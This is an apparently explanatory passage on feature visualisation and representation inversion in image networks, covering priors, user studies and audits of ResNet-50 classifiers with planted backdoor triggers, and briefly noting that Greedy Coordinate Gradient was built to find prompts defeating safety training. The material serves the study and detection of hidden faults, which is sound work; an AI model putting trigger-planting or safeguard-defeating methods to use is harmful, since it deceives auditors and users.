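The total variation penalty is highest for noise, whether its exponent β is 1 or 2. With β = 1, the penalty is no higher for a sharp edge than for a gradual slope, so edges can remain, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this setting left isolated spikes in their images. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes and made the images blurrier. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect, and *Feature Visualization* notes that all such priors suppress real edges along with the noise.

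With *random shifts*, also called jitter, the program moves the image a few pixels in a random direction before each step and moves it back afterwards. In AlexNet, the first layer's filters move four pixels at a time, so a fine pattern may activate them strongly only when it lines up with their positions. A one-pixel shift breaks that alignment, and the next gradient may undo the pattern. A broad shape such as an eye still activates the same later units after a small shift, so successive steps reinforce it. *Feature Visualization* also rotates the image by up to 5 degrees and rescales it by up to 5% before each of 2,560 steps.

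Yosinski and colleagues combined four operations. They shrank all pixel values towards zero, blurred the image, zeroed the weakest pixels, and zeroed the pixels that contributed least to the activation. They estimated those contributions by multiplying the gradient by the input, which gives an attribution score. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by eye. No combination was best for everything, since some showed fine texture and others broad shapes.

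These priors control only small neighbourhoods of pixels, so an image of a bell pepper may contain several shiny green fragments instead of one whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the network may have learned only the fragments, or the repetition may result from changing the image pixel by pixel, because adding another fragment is an easy way to raise the activation.

### Describing the image as waves

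*Fourier parameterisation* represents an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that change at every pixel. The search then adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. For an input with only two numbers there are two waves, the average m and the difference d:

x1 = m + s·d, x2 = m − s·d

The constant s scales the finer wave. At (3, 1) the gradient of y with respect to the two inputs is (1, 3), so its gradient is 4 with respect to m and −2s with respect to d. A step along these gradients changes the inputs in proportion to

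(4 − 2s², 4 + 2s²)

If s is 1, this is (2, 6), the same direction as before. If s is 0.1, it is (3.98, 4.02), so the step changes the average and hardly affects the difference. The scaling is essential because switching from pixels to waves does not by itself change the direction of an ordinary gradient step. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, say that the Fourier form inherently suppresses fine noise, but this example shows that it need not. *Feature Visualization* scales the waves to give broad and fine ones equal energy in natural images, and also separates correlated colours.

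Scaling the waves changes the path the search takes but not which image has the highest activation. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the scaling only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior by leading to different local peaks. Zhu and Cangelosi used the Fourier form on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Images optimised for the "ladybug" output had red and black spots in all four networks, but the transformer's images were more diffuse.

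MACO, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, restricts the waves more strictly. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and searches only over the phases. With two numbers, the phase is just a plus or minus sign. If natural inputs have an average of size 2 and a difference of size 1 (with s = 1), only four inputs are possible:

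| Input | y |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 6 |
| (1, 3) | 8 |
| (−1, −3) | −2 |
| (−3, −1) | 0 |

The search would choose (1, 3). It can't produce static, because the fine wave is never stronger than in natural inputs, and the researcher doesn't have to balance a penalty against the activation. But an image with natural magnitudes can still look unnatural, because the phases determine where edges and shapes appear.

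### Learning what images look like

Researchers can also train a second network to supply the prior. In a 2016 method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a *generator network* G turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into an image. The researchers trained G to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a late layer in an image classifier, and to make the results look realistic. They then searched for the code c that maximises

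φ(G(c)) − R(c)

The gradient passes back through the network under study and then through G. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, so the images have natural colours and coherent shapes.

The drawback is that the search can find only images that G can produce. If a generator for the two-input network could produce only inputs in which x1 is three times x2, the best input of length 1 would be (0.95, 0.32), where y is 1.90 instead of 2.83. The ratio of 3 to 1 would come entirely from the generator. *Feature Visualization* likewise notes that learned priors give the most realistic images but may leave it unclear which details came from the network under study.

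VITAL, which Gorgun and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes its prior from real images without using a generator. It steers the search towards images that produce internal activations with statistics similar to those from real photographs. It also accounts for which of these activations matter to the unit being visualised.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to searching for a single best image. In a space with many dimensions, the most probable point can be unlike a typical one. For example, if an image has 10,000 pixels and each value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image is uniformly grey. But almost every image drawn from the distribution looks like static and lies at a distance of about 100 from the grey one. The single best image is therefore a poor guide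 to the range of images that activate a unit.

Their alternative is to draw many images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, s(x) is the activation and β sets how much the activation counts. Among all distributions with the same average activation, q is the closest to p, as measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the only natural inputs to the two-input network are (3, 1) and (1, 3), with equal probability. To study h2, which is 2 and 0 on these inputs, set β to 0.5. The weights are then e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so 73% of the samples are (3, 1) and 27% are (1, 3). A larger β would make (3, 1) more common, but no value would produce an input that never occurs naturally.

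For photographs, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. At each step, the model estimates the finished image. Their method calculates the gradient of the activation on this estimate and uses it to adjust the step. They compared the method with MACO on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, adjusting each method to give similar activations. Four people scored how clear the images' shared meaning was, from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made them. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92.

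This comparison measures clarity. A strong prior could improve clarity even if it hid something unnatural that the model responds to, a risk Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Their method is also slower and needs more memory than ordinary activation maximisation.

### Recovering an input from its activations

In representation inversion, researchers use the same search to find an input that reproduces a layer's recorded activations. If several different inputs reproduce them, the layer has discarded the information that distinguishes those inputs.

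In the two-input network, suppose the recorded activations are (4, 2). The search minimises

(h1 − 4)² + (h2 − 2)²

At (1, 0), where both activations are 1, the gradient is (−8, −4). Subtracting a quarter of it gives (3, 1), the original input. The search needs only one step here because the network is simple.

Now suppose the recorded activations are (4, 0), which many inputs produce. The same search leads to (2, 2) if it starts from (1, 0) and to (1.5, 2.5) if it starts from (0, 1). Both results reproduce the activations exactly. A prior that favours small or smooth inputs would always select (2, 2), even if the original was (1, 3). The prior can therefore make an inversion look more certain than the activations justify.

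Mahendran and Vedaldi started each inversion from random noise, so the activations were the only information about the original photograph. In AlexNet and two other classifiers, they could recover the photograph almost exactly from the first few layers. Later convolutional layers still preserved details of the photograph, but less sharply. The next layers, which no longer keep a grid of positions, gave images with similar parts in different arrangements. Even the 1,000 class scores at the end retained some details of the original.

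Several inversions of the same activations can show which differences between images have little effect on a layer. Inversions of a monkey photograph from one late layer contained several copies of the monkey's parts in different positions, and the eye was about 20% larger than in the original. Such differences could also mean that the search had failed, so Mahendran and Vedaldi checked how closely each image reproduced the activations. They ran 24 searches for each of 24 photographs, and the errors varied little between starting points except with the strongest prior. With a suitable prior for each layer, the network usually gave more than 80% of the reconstructions the same class as the original photograph. These checks support the conclusion that the later layers produce nearly the same activations for the original and the rearranged versions.

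Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, tested how accurate the recorded activations need to be by adding random noise to a layer's activations before inverting them. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they could recover the photograph accurately when the correlation between the noisy and original activations was only about 0.3. They attribute this to redundancy, meaning that many units carry overlapping information, so errors in some can cancel errors in others. The middle layer of the two-input network has no such redundancy, so if noise changes its activations from (4, 2) to (4.4, 2), the inversion gives (3.2, 1.2) instead of (3, 1).

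### Searching for text

Tokens are discrete, so a search can't change them gradually the way it can change pixels. It can change embeddings gradually, but it may end at a list of numbers that doesn't match any token.

For representation inversion, Onoo and colleagues give every possible token a score at each position in the text, because scores, unlike tokens, can change gradually. They convert the scores into embeddings, run the language model and adjust the scores to bring its activations closer to the recorded ones. They tested this on BERT and on models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, using 64 passages of web text, and counted a passage as recovered if fewer than 30% of its tokens were wrong. This threshold allows many mistakes, so the result shows that the activations preserve much of the text, but not necessarily every word. As with images, they could recover text from activations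 that noise had moved far from their original values.

Activation maximisation for text has no recorded activations to aim for, so it needs another way to keep the result readable. In *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024), Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding prompts that defeat a model's safety training. Their version changes a prompt by replacing tokens:

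1. Use the gradient to estimate how each possible replacement would affect the target.
2. Choose some of the promising replacements and run the model on each changed prompt.
3. Keep the prompts that score best, and repeat.

A prompt of 12 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 600,000 single-token replacements, too many to test individually at every step. One gradient estimates the effect of each one, but the estimates can be wrong because replacing a token is a large change. Suppose the two-input network is at (3, 1) and can move only to (1, 3) or (6, 1). The gradient (1, 3) predicts that y will rise by 4 at (1, 3) and by 3 at (6, 1). The actual rises are 2 and 3, because h2 switches off on the way to (1, 3). Running the network on both inputs corrects the ranking.

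The equivalent of an image prior is a penalty on unpredictable text:

φ(prompt) − λ · (average surprise per token)

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it, based on the tokens before it. A prompt's score is its activation minus λ times its average surprise. Suppose one prompt has an activation of 10 and an average surprise of 9, and another has 7 and 4. With λ = 0.1, the first scores higher, at 9.1 to 6.6. With λ = 1, the second scores higher, at 3 to 1. Thompson and colleagues searched with many values of λ at once, which produced prompts ranging from fluent text with a moderate activation to near-gibberish with a very high one. They used the method on single units, output scores and chosen directions in a layer's activations.

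## What a synthesised image does and does not establish

Suppose activation maximisation on one unit produces an image full of black and white stripes, and a researcher labels the unit a stripe detector. The label depends on three premises: that this image activates the unit more strongly than any other, that the unit responds to the stripes a person sees in it, and that it also responds to stripes in ordinary photographs. A researcher can partly check the first in seconds by running the network. The other two are harder to test, and the evidence for them is weaker than the clarity of many synthesised images suggests.

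### Whether the image activates the unit most

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) compared synthesised images for 90 units inside the image classifier ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most strongly. The synthesised image activated the unit more strongly than the photograph did in about 31% of comparisons for images made with the Fourier parameterisation, 26% for MACO and 56% for their own method, VITAL. They also synthesised images for ResNet-50's output classes. The network assigned 21% of the Fourier images, 29% of the MACO images and 99.9% of the VITAL images to the intended class.

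The likely cause is the random changes that researchers use to get cleaner images. In this comparison, the Fourier and MACO searches added noise and worked on random crops, each covering about a quarter of the image. They therefore maximised the average response to noisy crops instead of the response to the whole image. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MACO, measured the effect of such changes in a vision transformer. The logit for the chosen class was about 5.1 with both noise and crops, 8.2 without the crops, and 11.7 without either, but the images became less natural on both of the paper's measures as these changes were removed.

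*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite pattern, in which synthesised images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. The two findings are compatible because the settings differ, but together they mean that researchers have to compare each synthesised image's activation with those of the best photographs. Even an image that passes this check is only the strongest activator that one search found under one image prior.

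### What a maximum leaves open

Consider two units whose inputs lie between 0 and 1:

f = x1 + 3·x2, g = 3·x1 + x2

The first is the formula for y in the two-input network when x1 > x2 > 0. Both units have their minimum output, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 4, at (1, 1), so searching for these points gives identical results for both. But at (1, 0), f outputs 1 and g outputs 3, which are near opposite ends of that range.

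Geirhos and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They asked how well someone could predict a unit's activation on any input from four facts: the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, and those two activations. Guessing the midpoint between the two activations gives an error of at most half the range. No rule based on these four facts can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any rule and any network, there is another network with the same four facts on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some input. The four facts are not even enough to predict reliably whether an activation is closer to the highest or to the lowest value.

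The result still holds for networks that minimise their training loss, and for functions that never decrease as an input rises. Of the function types the paper lists, only constant functions and straight lines with a single input have full guarantees. Someone who knows that a function changes slowly enough can at least tell which end of the range an activation is closer to.

Like the theorem about attribution scores, this is a worst-case result. It shows that a synthesised image is not guaranteed to be informative about a unit, though such images may still be informative about many real units. It also assumes that the researcher has only one highest and one lowest input.

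### Units with more than one peak

A unit that computes |x1 − x2| has two peaks among inputs of length 1, at (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). A search that starts from (1, 0) finds the first, and a search from (0, 1) finds the second. The first result alone suggests that the unit responds to a high x1 and a low x2, but it responds just as strongly to a low x1 and a high x2.

Polysemantic units raise the same problem. If a unit responds to both cat faces and car fronts, a single image may show only one of them, or a blend that looks like neither. Görgün and colleagues tried to separate the meanings of such units by sorting image patches into groups and synthesising one image per group. The images for one ResNet-50 channel showed a burrito and the body of a dog, and those for another showed a mattress and a race car. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many units have several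 meanings. The sorting method also divides the patches into as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the unit has only one meaning.

### Whether photographs take the same path

In the two-input network, the search for a high y ended at (0.71, 0.71), where h2 is inactive. If all ordinary inputs have x1 > x2 > 0, then h2 is active on every one of them and lowers y. In that case, the synthesised input produces its high y without h2, even though h2 affects the output for every ordinary input.

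Geirhos and colleagues looked for this effect in Inception-V1, using synthesised images for its output classes. An output unit is a good test case because its intended meaning is known. In each layer, they correlated the activations for a class's synthesised image with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes.

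Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised images scored about 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat had no more in common with the synthesised cat than with a photograph of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in low-level features such as texture, but they expected more overlap in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects.

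Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion goes somewhat further than their test, which covered one method and the output units of one network. An image can correctly show what excites an output unit even if it produces unusual intermediate activations. But researchers can't use such an image to work out which earlier units contribute to the network's response to a photograph. Someone with access to a network can also manipulate its visualisations, so Geirhos and colleagues advise regulators not to rely on them when auditing a network that another party trained.

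### What people can predict from the images

If a synthesised image shows what a unit responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict the unit's response to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with channels of Inception-V1. Participants saw one photograph that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They were also shown reference images for the channel, which were either synthesised by the method from *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet.

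| Reference images | Correct with synthesised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine highest and nine lowest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine highest and nine lowest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One highest only, second experiment | about 65% | 73% |

The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23. Without any reference images, people performed close to chance, so the synthesised images helped. But the photographs helped more, which surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included them only as a baseline. People were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Experts in convolutional networks did no better than other participants. Using channels picked for their clear visualisations did not help significantly either.

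The participants were judging other photographs, which might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage in this task. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. They add that supporters of synthesised images had counted it as a strength that these images don't depend on natural ones, because they should then show more precisely what a unit detects. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which one a unit responds to, whereas a synthesised image can show an eye without a face.

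Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this supposed advantage. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square covering part of it. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responded to eyes, for instance, would choose the copy with visible eyes.

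Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, did the task, four with different kinds of reference images and one with none. Those with none were right 60% of the time, probably because the covered object was often a good clue. Those with synthesised images were right about 67% of the time, and those with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch were right 66 to 67% of the time. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain these scores, because two of the researchers did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

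A square of fixed size often covers too much or too little of the relevant feature, but this limits every group's performance equally. The experiment gave no sign that synthesised images help people separate causes from things that merely accompany them better than photographs do.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original task on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine image models. They collected more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 of which passed all their quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. People did worse with synthesised images in every model for which these were made. The study did not use synthesised images for vision transformers, which had no generally accepted method for producing them.

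In a slightly harder version of the task, run for two of the models, participants judged photographs from around the top and bottom 1% of activations instead of the most extreme photographs in the dataset. Performance fell close to chance with synthesised references and also dropped sharply with photographic ones, so people learn little about a unit's more moderate responses from seeing its strongest examples, synthesised or photographic. The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues would lead us to expect this.

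Newer methods do better than the one in these experiments. Fel and colleagues gave 174 people a similar task with covered photographs, using the output units of three networks. The older synthesised images did not significantly improve results over having no images, but images made with MACO did. Görgün and colleagues tested 42 people on units inside ResNet-50. Participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older method. Neither team reports how people did with photographs as references, so it is unclear whether the newer images would help more than photographs.

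### Meaning that comes from the prior

Researchers add an image prior to make a synthesised image look natural. *"I know it when I see it"* argues that this interprets the image before anyone looks at it. The prior expresses the unit's response in terms of natural images, and the viewer recognises natural things in the result. The essay also cites work by Szegedy and colleagues in which arbitrary combinations of units gave images as meaningful as those for single units. If so, a recognisable image is weak evidence that the researcher has found a meaningful part of the network.

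Yahoo built a classifier to detect pictures unsuitable for the workplace. In 2016 Gabriel Goh synthesised the images that it scored as most suitable, and they showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh suggested that the training data probably included landscapes as examples of acceptable pictures. This is plausible, but Goh used a generator network as the prior, and a generator trained on photographs could have supplied some of the scenery itself. The images can't settle the question, and a better test would be to compare the classifier's scores for real photographs of landscapes and of other harmless subjects.

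Görgün and colleagues' checks show how much a prior can contribute. VITAL normally bases an image of a class on the statistics of 50 photographs from that class. When they added 20 photographs from outside the class, ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the synthesised images to the intended class. But CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised the class in only 47% of them, down from 67%. ResNet-50 was unchanged, so the photographs caused the difference in appearance.

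In another check, Görgün and colleagues used attribution scores to limit the image to features that mattered for the class. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, this left mainly the cap and the colour of the spores, while the ordinary VITAL image also showed other parts, such as the stem. They describe a trade-off between how easily people can interpret an image and how well it matches the network's reasoning.

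Even a weaker prior can hide part of what a unit responds to. In the two-input network, h2 is highest at (0.71, −0.71) among inputs of length 1. If natural inputs are never negative, a prior that enforces this moves the peak to (1, 0). The new peak is more useful for predicting h2 on natural inputs, but it does not show that a negative x2 would activate h2 even more. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal some of what a model has learned, including features it should not be using.

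### Showing more than the peak

*"I know it when I see it"* recommends replacing single images with many. This helps with units that have several peaks, and in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people tended to do better with nine reference images than with one. *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* extends the idea to responses below the peak. Its method searches for a set of inputs that are as different from one another as possible, while keeping the activation of each one within a chosen range:

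maximise Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², subject to z₁ ≤ f(xᵢ) ≤ z₂ for every i

For h2 in the two-input network, with a range from 1 to 2, the set might include (5, 4), (1, −0.5) and (−3, −4.5). Neither input is consistently high or low across the three, but x1 is always 1 to 2 larger than x2. The samples therefore show that h2 responds to the difference between the inputs, which the peak at (0.71, −0.71) does not show.

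For images, the method measures distances between encoded images because raw pixel distances are too sensitive to small changes. In one example, it produced 500 images for each of several activation ranges of a "volcano" output unit. Images with high and low activations all showed volcanoes, but those with high activations had more lava and smoke. A single best image could not have revealed this pattern. However, the method relies on a generator network, so the objection about priors applies to every image it produces.

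The simplest remedy is to show photographs from the dataset next to the synthesised images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this, although in the covered-photograph experiment showing both worked no better than showing photographs alone. Photographs are also limited, because real images seldom reach a unit's highest activations.

Zhou and colleagues identify another problem with collecting every photograph above a threshold. Suppose 100 photographs have an activation above 5, but only 10 of them are above 6. With a threshold of 5, 90% of the examples barely qualify, and raising the threshold to 6 would discard them all, which could change the unit's apparent meaning. This is one reason they sample from the whole natural distribution instead, although their method still depends on a diffusion model's approximation of that distribution.

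Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses about a network and other methods to confirm them. For example, Görgün and colleagues visualised the three units in ResNet-50's last hidden layer that were most relevant to the class "pineapple". The images suggested that the class depends partly on groups of fruit, which are common in its training photographs. To test this, a researcher could photograph a pineapple alone and then among other fruit, and compare the units' activations and the class score. Photographs of mixed fruit without a pineapple would show whether the other fruit is enough to activate the units.

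## The classes compared on faults planted in a network

Researchers can check whether a visualisation correctly reveals a fault if they planted the fault themselves. For example, they can give a network a *trigger*, such as a sticker that makes it call any picture a bullfrog, and confirm that the trigger works. They can then see whether a visualisation method leads people who don't know the trigger to find it. If an image suggests that ResNet-50 relies on groups of fruit to recognise a pineapple, researchers can't mark it right or wrong, because nobody knows for certain whether the network does this.

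Planted faults also resemble the natural ones that ordinary testing misses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test images often contain the same misleading patterns as the training images, so a network that relies on those patterns still scores well. But planted faults may be easier to find, because networks tend to learn an unusually strong link between a trigger and the wrong answer.

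### Known and unknown triggers

Suppose the two-input network contains an unwanted third unit, h3 = ReLU(x2 − 5), and the output is now

y = 2·h1 − h2 + 10·h3

If ordinary inputs lie between 0 and 4, h3 is zero on all of them. At (3, 1) the output is still 6, the gradient is still (1, 3), and integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values from a baseline of zero are unchanged. No attribution map of an ordinary input can show the fault. At (3, 6), where h3 is active, integrated gradients give x2 a score of 22 instead of 12.

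A search for a high output can find the trigger without being given an input that contains it. If the search starts from (3, 1) and adds half the gradient at each step, it passes through (3.5, 2.5), (4, 4) and (5, 5) to (6, 6), where h3 is active. But it reaches h3 only because raising x2 already raised y. If the unwanted unit were ReLU(−x1 − 5), the trigger would be an x1 below −5, and the same search would move away from it.

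A map can also miss a fault when the trigger's absence causes the mistake, because a map of a picture has no obvious way to show what is missing from it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to their pictures, and it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep.

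### Twelve triggers in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested attribution and synthesis methods on a ResNet-50 with 12 planted triggers, four of each of three kinds.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | a smiley emoji turns any picture into a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
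| Style | the texture of jelly beans turns a piggy bank into a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | a fork anywhere in the scene gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on pictures of one class. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by just 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues gave the attribution methods a large advantage by using pictures that already contained a patch trigger. They ran 16 methods on 100 such pictures and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's true position. Their baseline was an edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods, including plain gradients and LIME, did slightly better than it on average.

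This measure is harsh because it treats the whole patch as the correct answer. A map that highlights only the smiley's eyes and mouth scores lower, even if the network uses nothing else. In an updated version of *Auditing Visualizations* (2022), Denain and Steinhardt note that most of the methods roughly located the trigger. Still, an engineer gains little from a map that is no better than an edge detector at locating the patch.

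### Searching without the trigger

For the synthesis methods, Casper and colleagues used no pictures containing triggers. Each method searched for something that would make the network give a particular wrong answer, such as "bullfrog". They compared nine methods:

- Four were versions of activation maximisation. They targeted either the output for the wrong class or ten inner units that strongly affected it. They represented the image either in Fourier form or through a small network that computes the colour of each pixel, known as a CPPN.
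- Two were existing ways of synthesising a patch that changes the answer. One of them, TABOR, was designed to reconstruct planted triggers.
- Two used an image generator to make the patches look more like real objects. One was new.
- SNAFUE, also new, looked for real image patches that the network represents in much the same way as successful synthetic ones.

A separate group of 100 people evaluated each method. For each trigger, they saw the method's ten best images and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods, bringing the total to 1,000 participants.

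No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. The best were SNAFUE, the two generator methods, and activation maximisation of the output with a CPPN. TABOR and both Fourier versions were the worst. The Fourier and CPPN searches for the output had the same target but represented the image differently, so the choice of representation can determine whether a person finds the fault. Images of inner units helped less than images of the output, perhaps because a trigger acts through many units at once and each unit also responds to other things. No method reliably revealed the style triggers. People who saw all nine sets of images did best, but their lead was not statistically significant.

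Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the scoring with CLIP, which compared the synthesised images with the eight options. People did better and were more consistent than CLIP.

Synthesis was easier to use in this test than it might be in a real audit, because the researchers knew which wrong answer to search for and the participants had the right trigger among their options. Someone auditing a classifier with 1,000 classes might have to run a search for every class and then work out what each image showed. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods achieve more than attribution with less information. This is plausible, but they scored attribution by correlation and synthesis by people's choices, so the results don't show how large the difference is.

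SNAFUE also found faults that nobody had planted. In a separate experiment on the smaller ResNet-18, it found that pasting an image of a cat onto a picture of an envelope could make the network classify the picture as "carton".

### Finding four secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest that removed the list of options. Entrants could use any method to try to name four secret triggers in the same network, all natural features: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

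| Entry | Method | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | patches from a retrained image generator | 4 |
| TextCAVs | sensitivity of the network to named concepts | 4 |
| FEUD | a synthesised trigger, redrawn by a diffusion model | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | activation maximisation with a weak image prior | 3 |
| SNAFUE | real image patches | 1 |

RFLA-Gen2 also beat the previous best score of 49% on the original 12 triggers. Style triggers remained hard to find.

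Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the faulty network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, listed concepts that affected the faulty network's output but not the clean network's. This method requires a clean copy of the network, which an auditor may not have.

Prototype Generation reported that maximising the class score tended to hide the triggers behind the ordinary features of the class, so its entry used a different target. The search in the two-input network has a similar problem, because it ends with both inputs high although only x2 sets off the fault.

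### Both classes on the same scale

Denain and Steinhardt compared the two classes more directly, using 24 faulty versions of ResNet-50 and 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting weights. For each photograph, they scored a faulty network by dividing the average distance between its visualisation and the normal ones by the average distance among the normal ones. A method detected a faulty network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every normal network.

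The synthesis method was caricaturisation, which exaggerates what a layer has detected in a given photograph. Because it needs an input, it lacks the main advantage of synthesis. The table shows how many networks each method detected.

| Fault | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger (6 networks) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on training images (4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
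| One class missing from training (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the methods detected nearly every fault in another group, but most of these faults clearly lowered accuracy on ordinary images, so an accuracy test would have caught them too. Some of the counts in the table change with a different measure of distance.

Denain and Steinhardt then mixed ordinary photographs with ones that contained the trigger, and checked which had the more unusual visualisations. With attribution, a triggered photograph scored as more unusual than an ordinary one at least 94% of the time. With caricatures, the result was close to chance in most layers. So caricatures were better at detecting the planted triggers from ordinary photographs, and attribution was better when some photographs contained the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy,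 so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes.

### Which faults people notice

A visualisation can reveal a fault without convincing anyone that the network is faulty. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, examined attribution maps for four kinds of fault:

- **Misleading backgrounds.** Every bird in the training images had sky behind it and every dog had bamboo. The maps highlighted the backgrounds.
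- **Wrong labels.** One training image in ten had the wrong label. The maps for these images looked much the same as those from a network trained with the right labels.
- **Lost weights.** Some of the weights were random. Guided backpropagation and several related methods gave almost unchanged maps, as in the randomisation tests.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** Maps for pictures of clothing often looked similar whether or not the network had trained on clothing, although they ranked the pixels differently.

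The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers and rate each one from 1 (definitely don't sell it) to 5 (definitely sell it). The testers saw the predictions with maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They firmly rejected networks with wrong labels, lost weights or unfamiliar inputs, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. For misleading backgrounds, the median ratings with the three kinds of map were 2, 2 and 3, and some testers still recommended the network. The testers might have relied more on the maps if they couldn't judge the predictions themselves.

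### Faults that nobody has described in advance

The researchers in the background experiment knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user does not know. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

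When the tag was in view, both the faulty and the normal networks' maps highlighted it. For plain gradients on dog photographs, the similarity between the map and the tag's true position was 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one, where 1 is a perfect match. Someone who saw either map might have concluded that the network relied on the tag. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur, even to someone looking for it.

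For images without the tag, the study compared maps from faulty and normal networks and concluded that the maps would not alert a user. The results only partly support this, because the maps did differ for three of the four methods. For those three, the similarity between the two sets of maps was 0.32 to 0.42, which the study treats as mostly weak. Still, the difference could not have shown a user a tag that wasn't in the image. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown signals.

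The 2022 study also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network. Half of the conditions included a warning about possible misleading signals. The table shows the median ratings for the faulty network, again from 1 to 5.

| What people saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
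| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more hesitant, but only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the network. TCAV measures how sensitive an output is to a concept the user chooses, so it helps most when the user already suspects the right concept.

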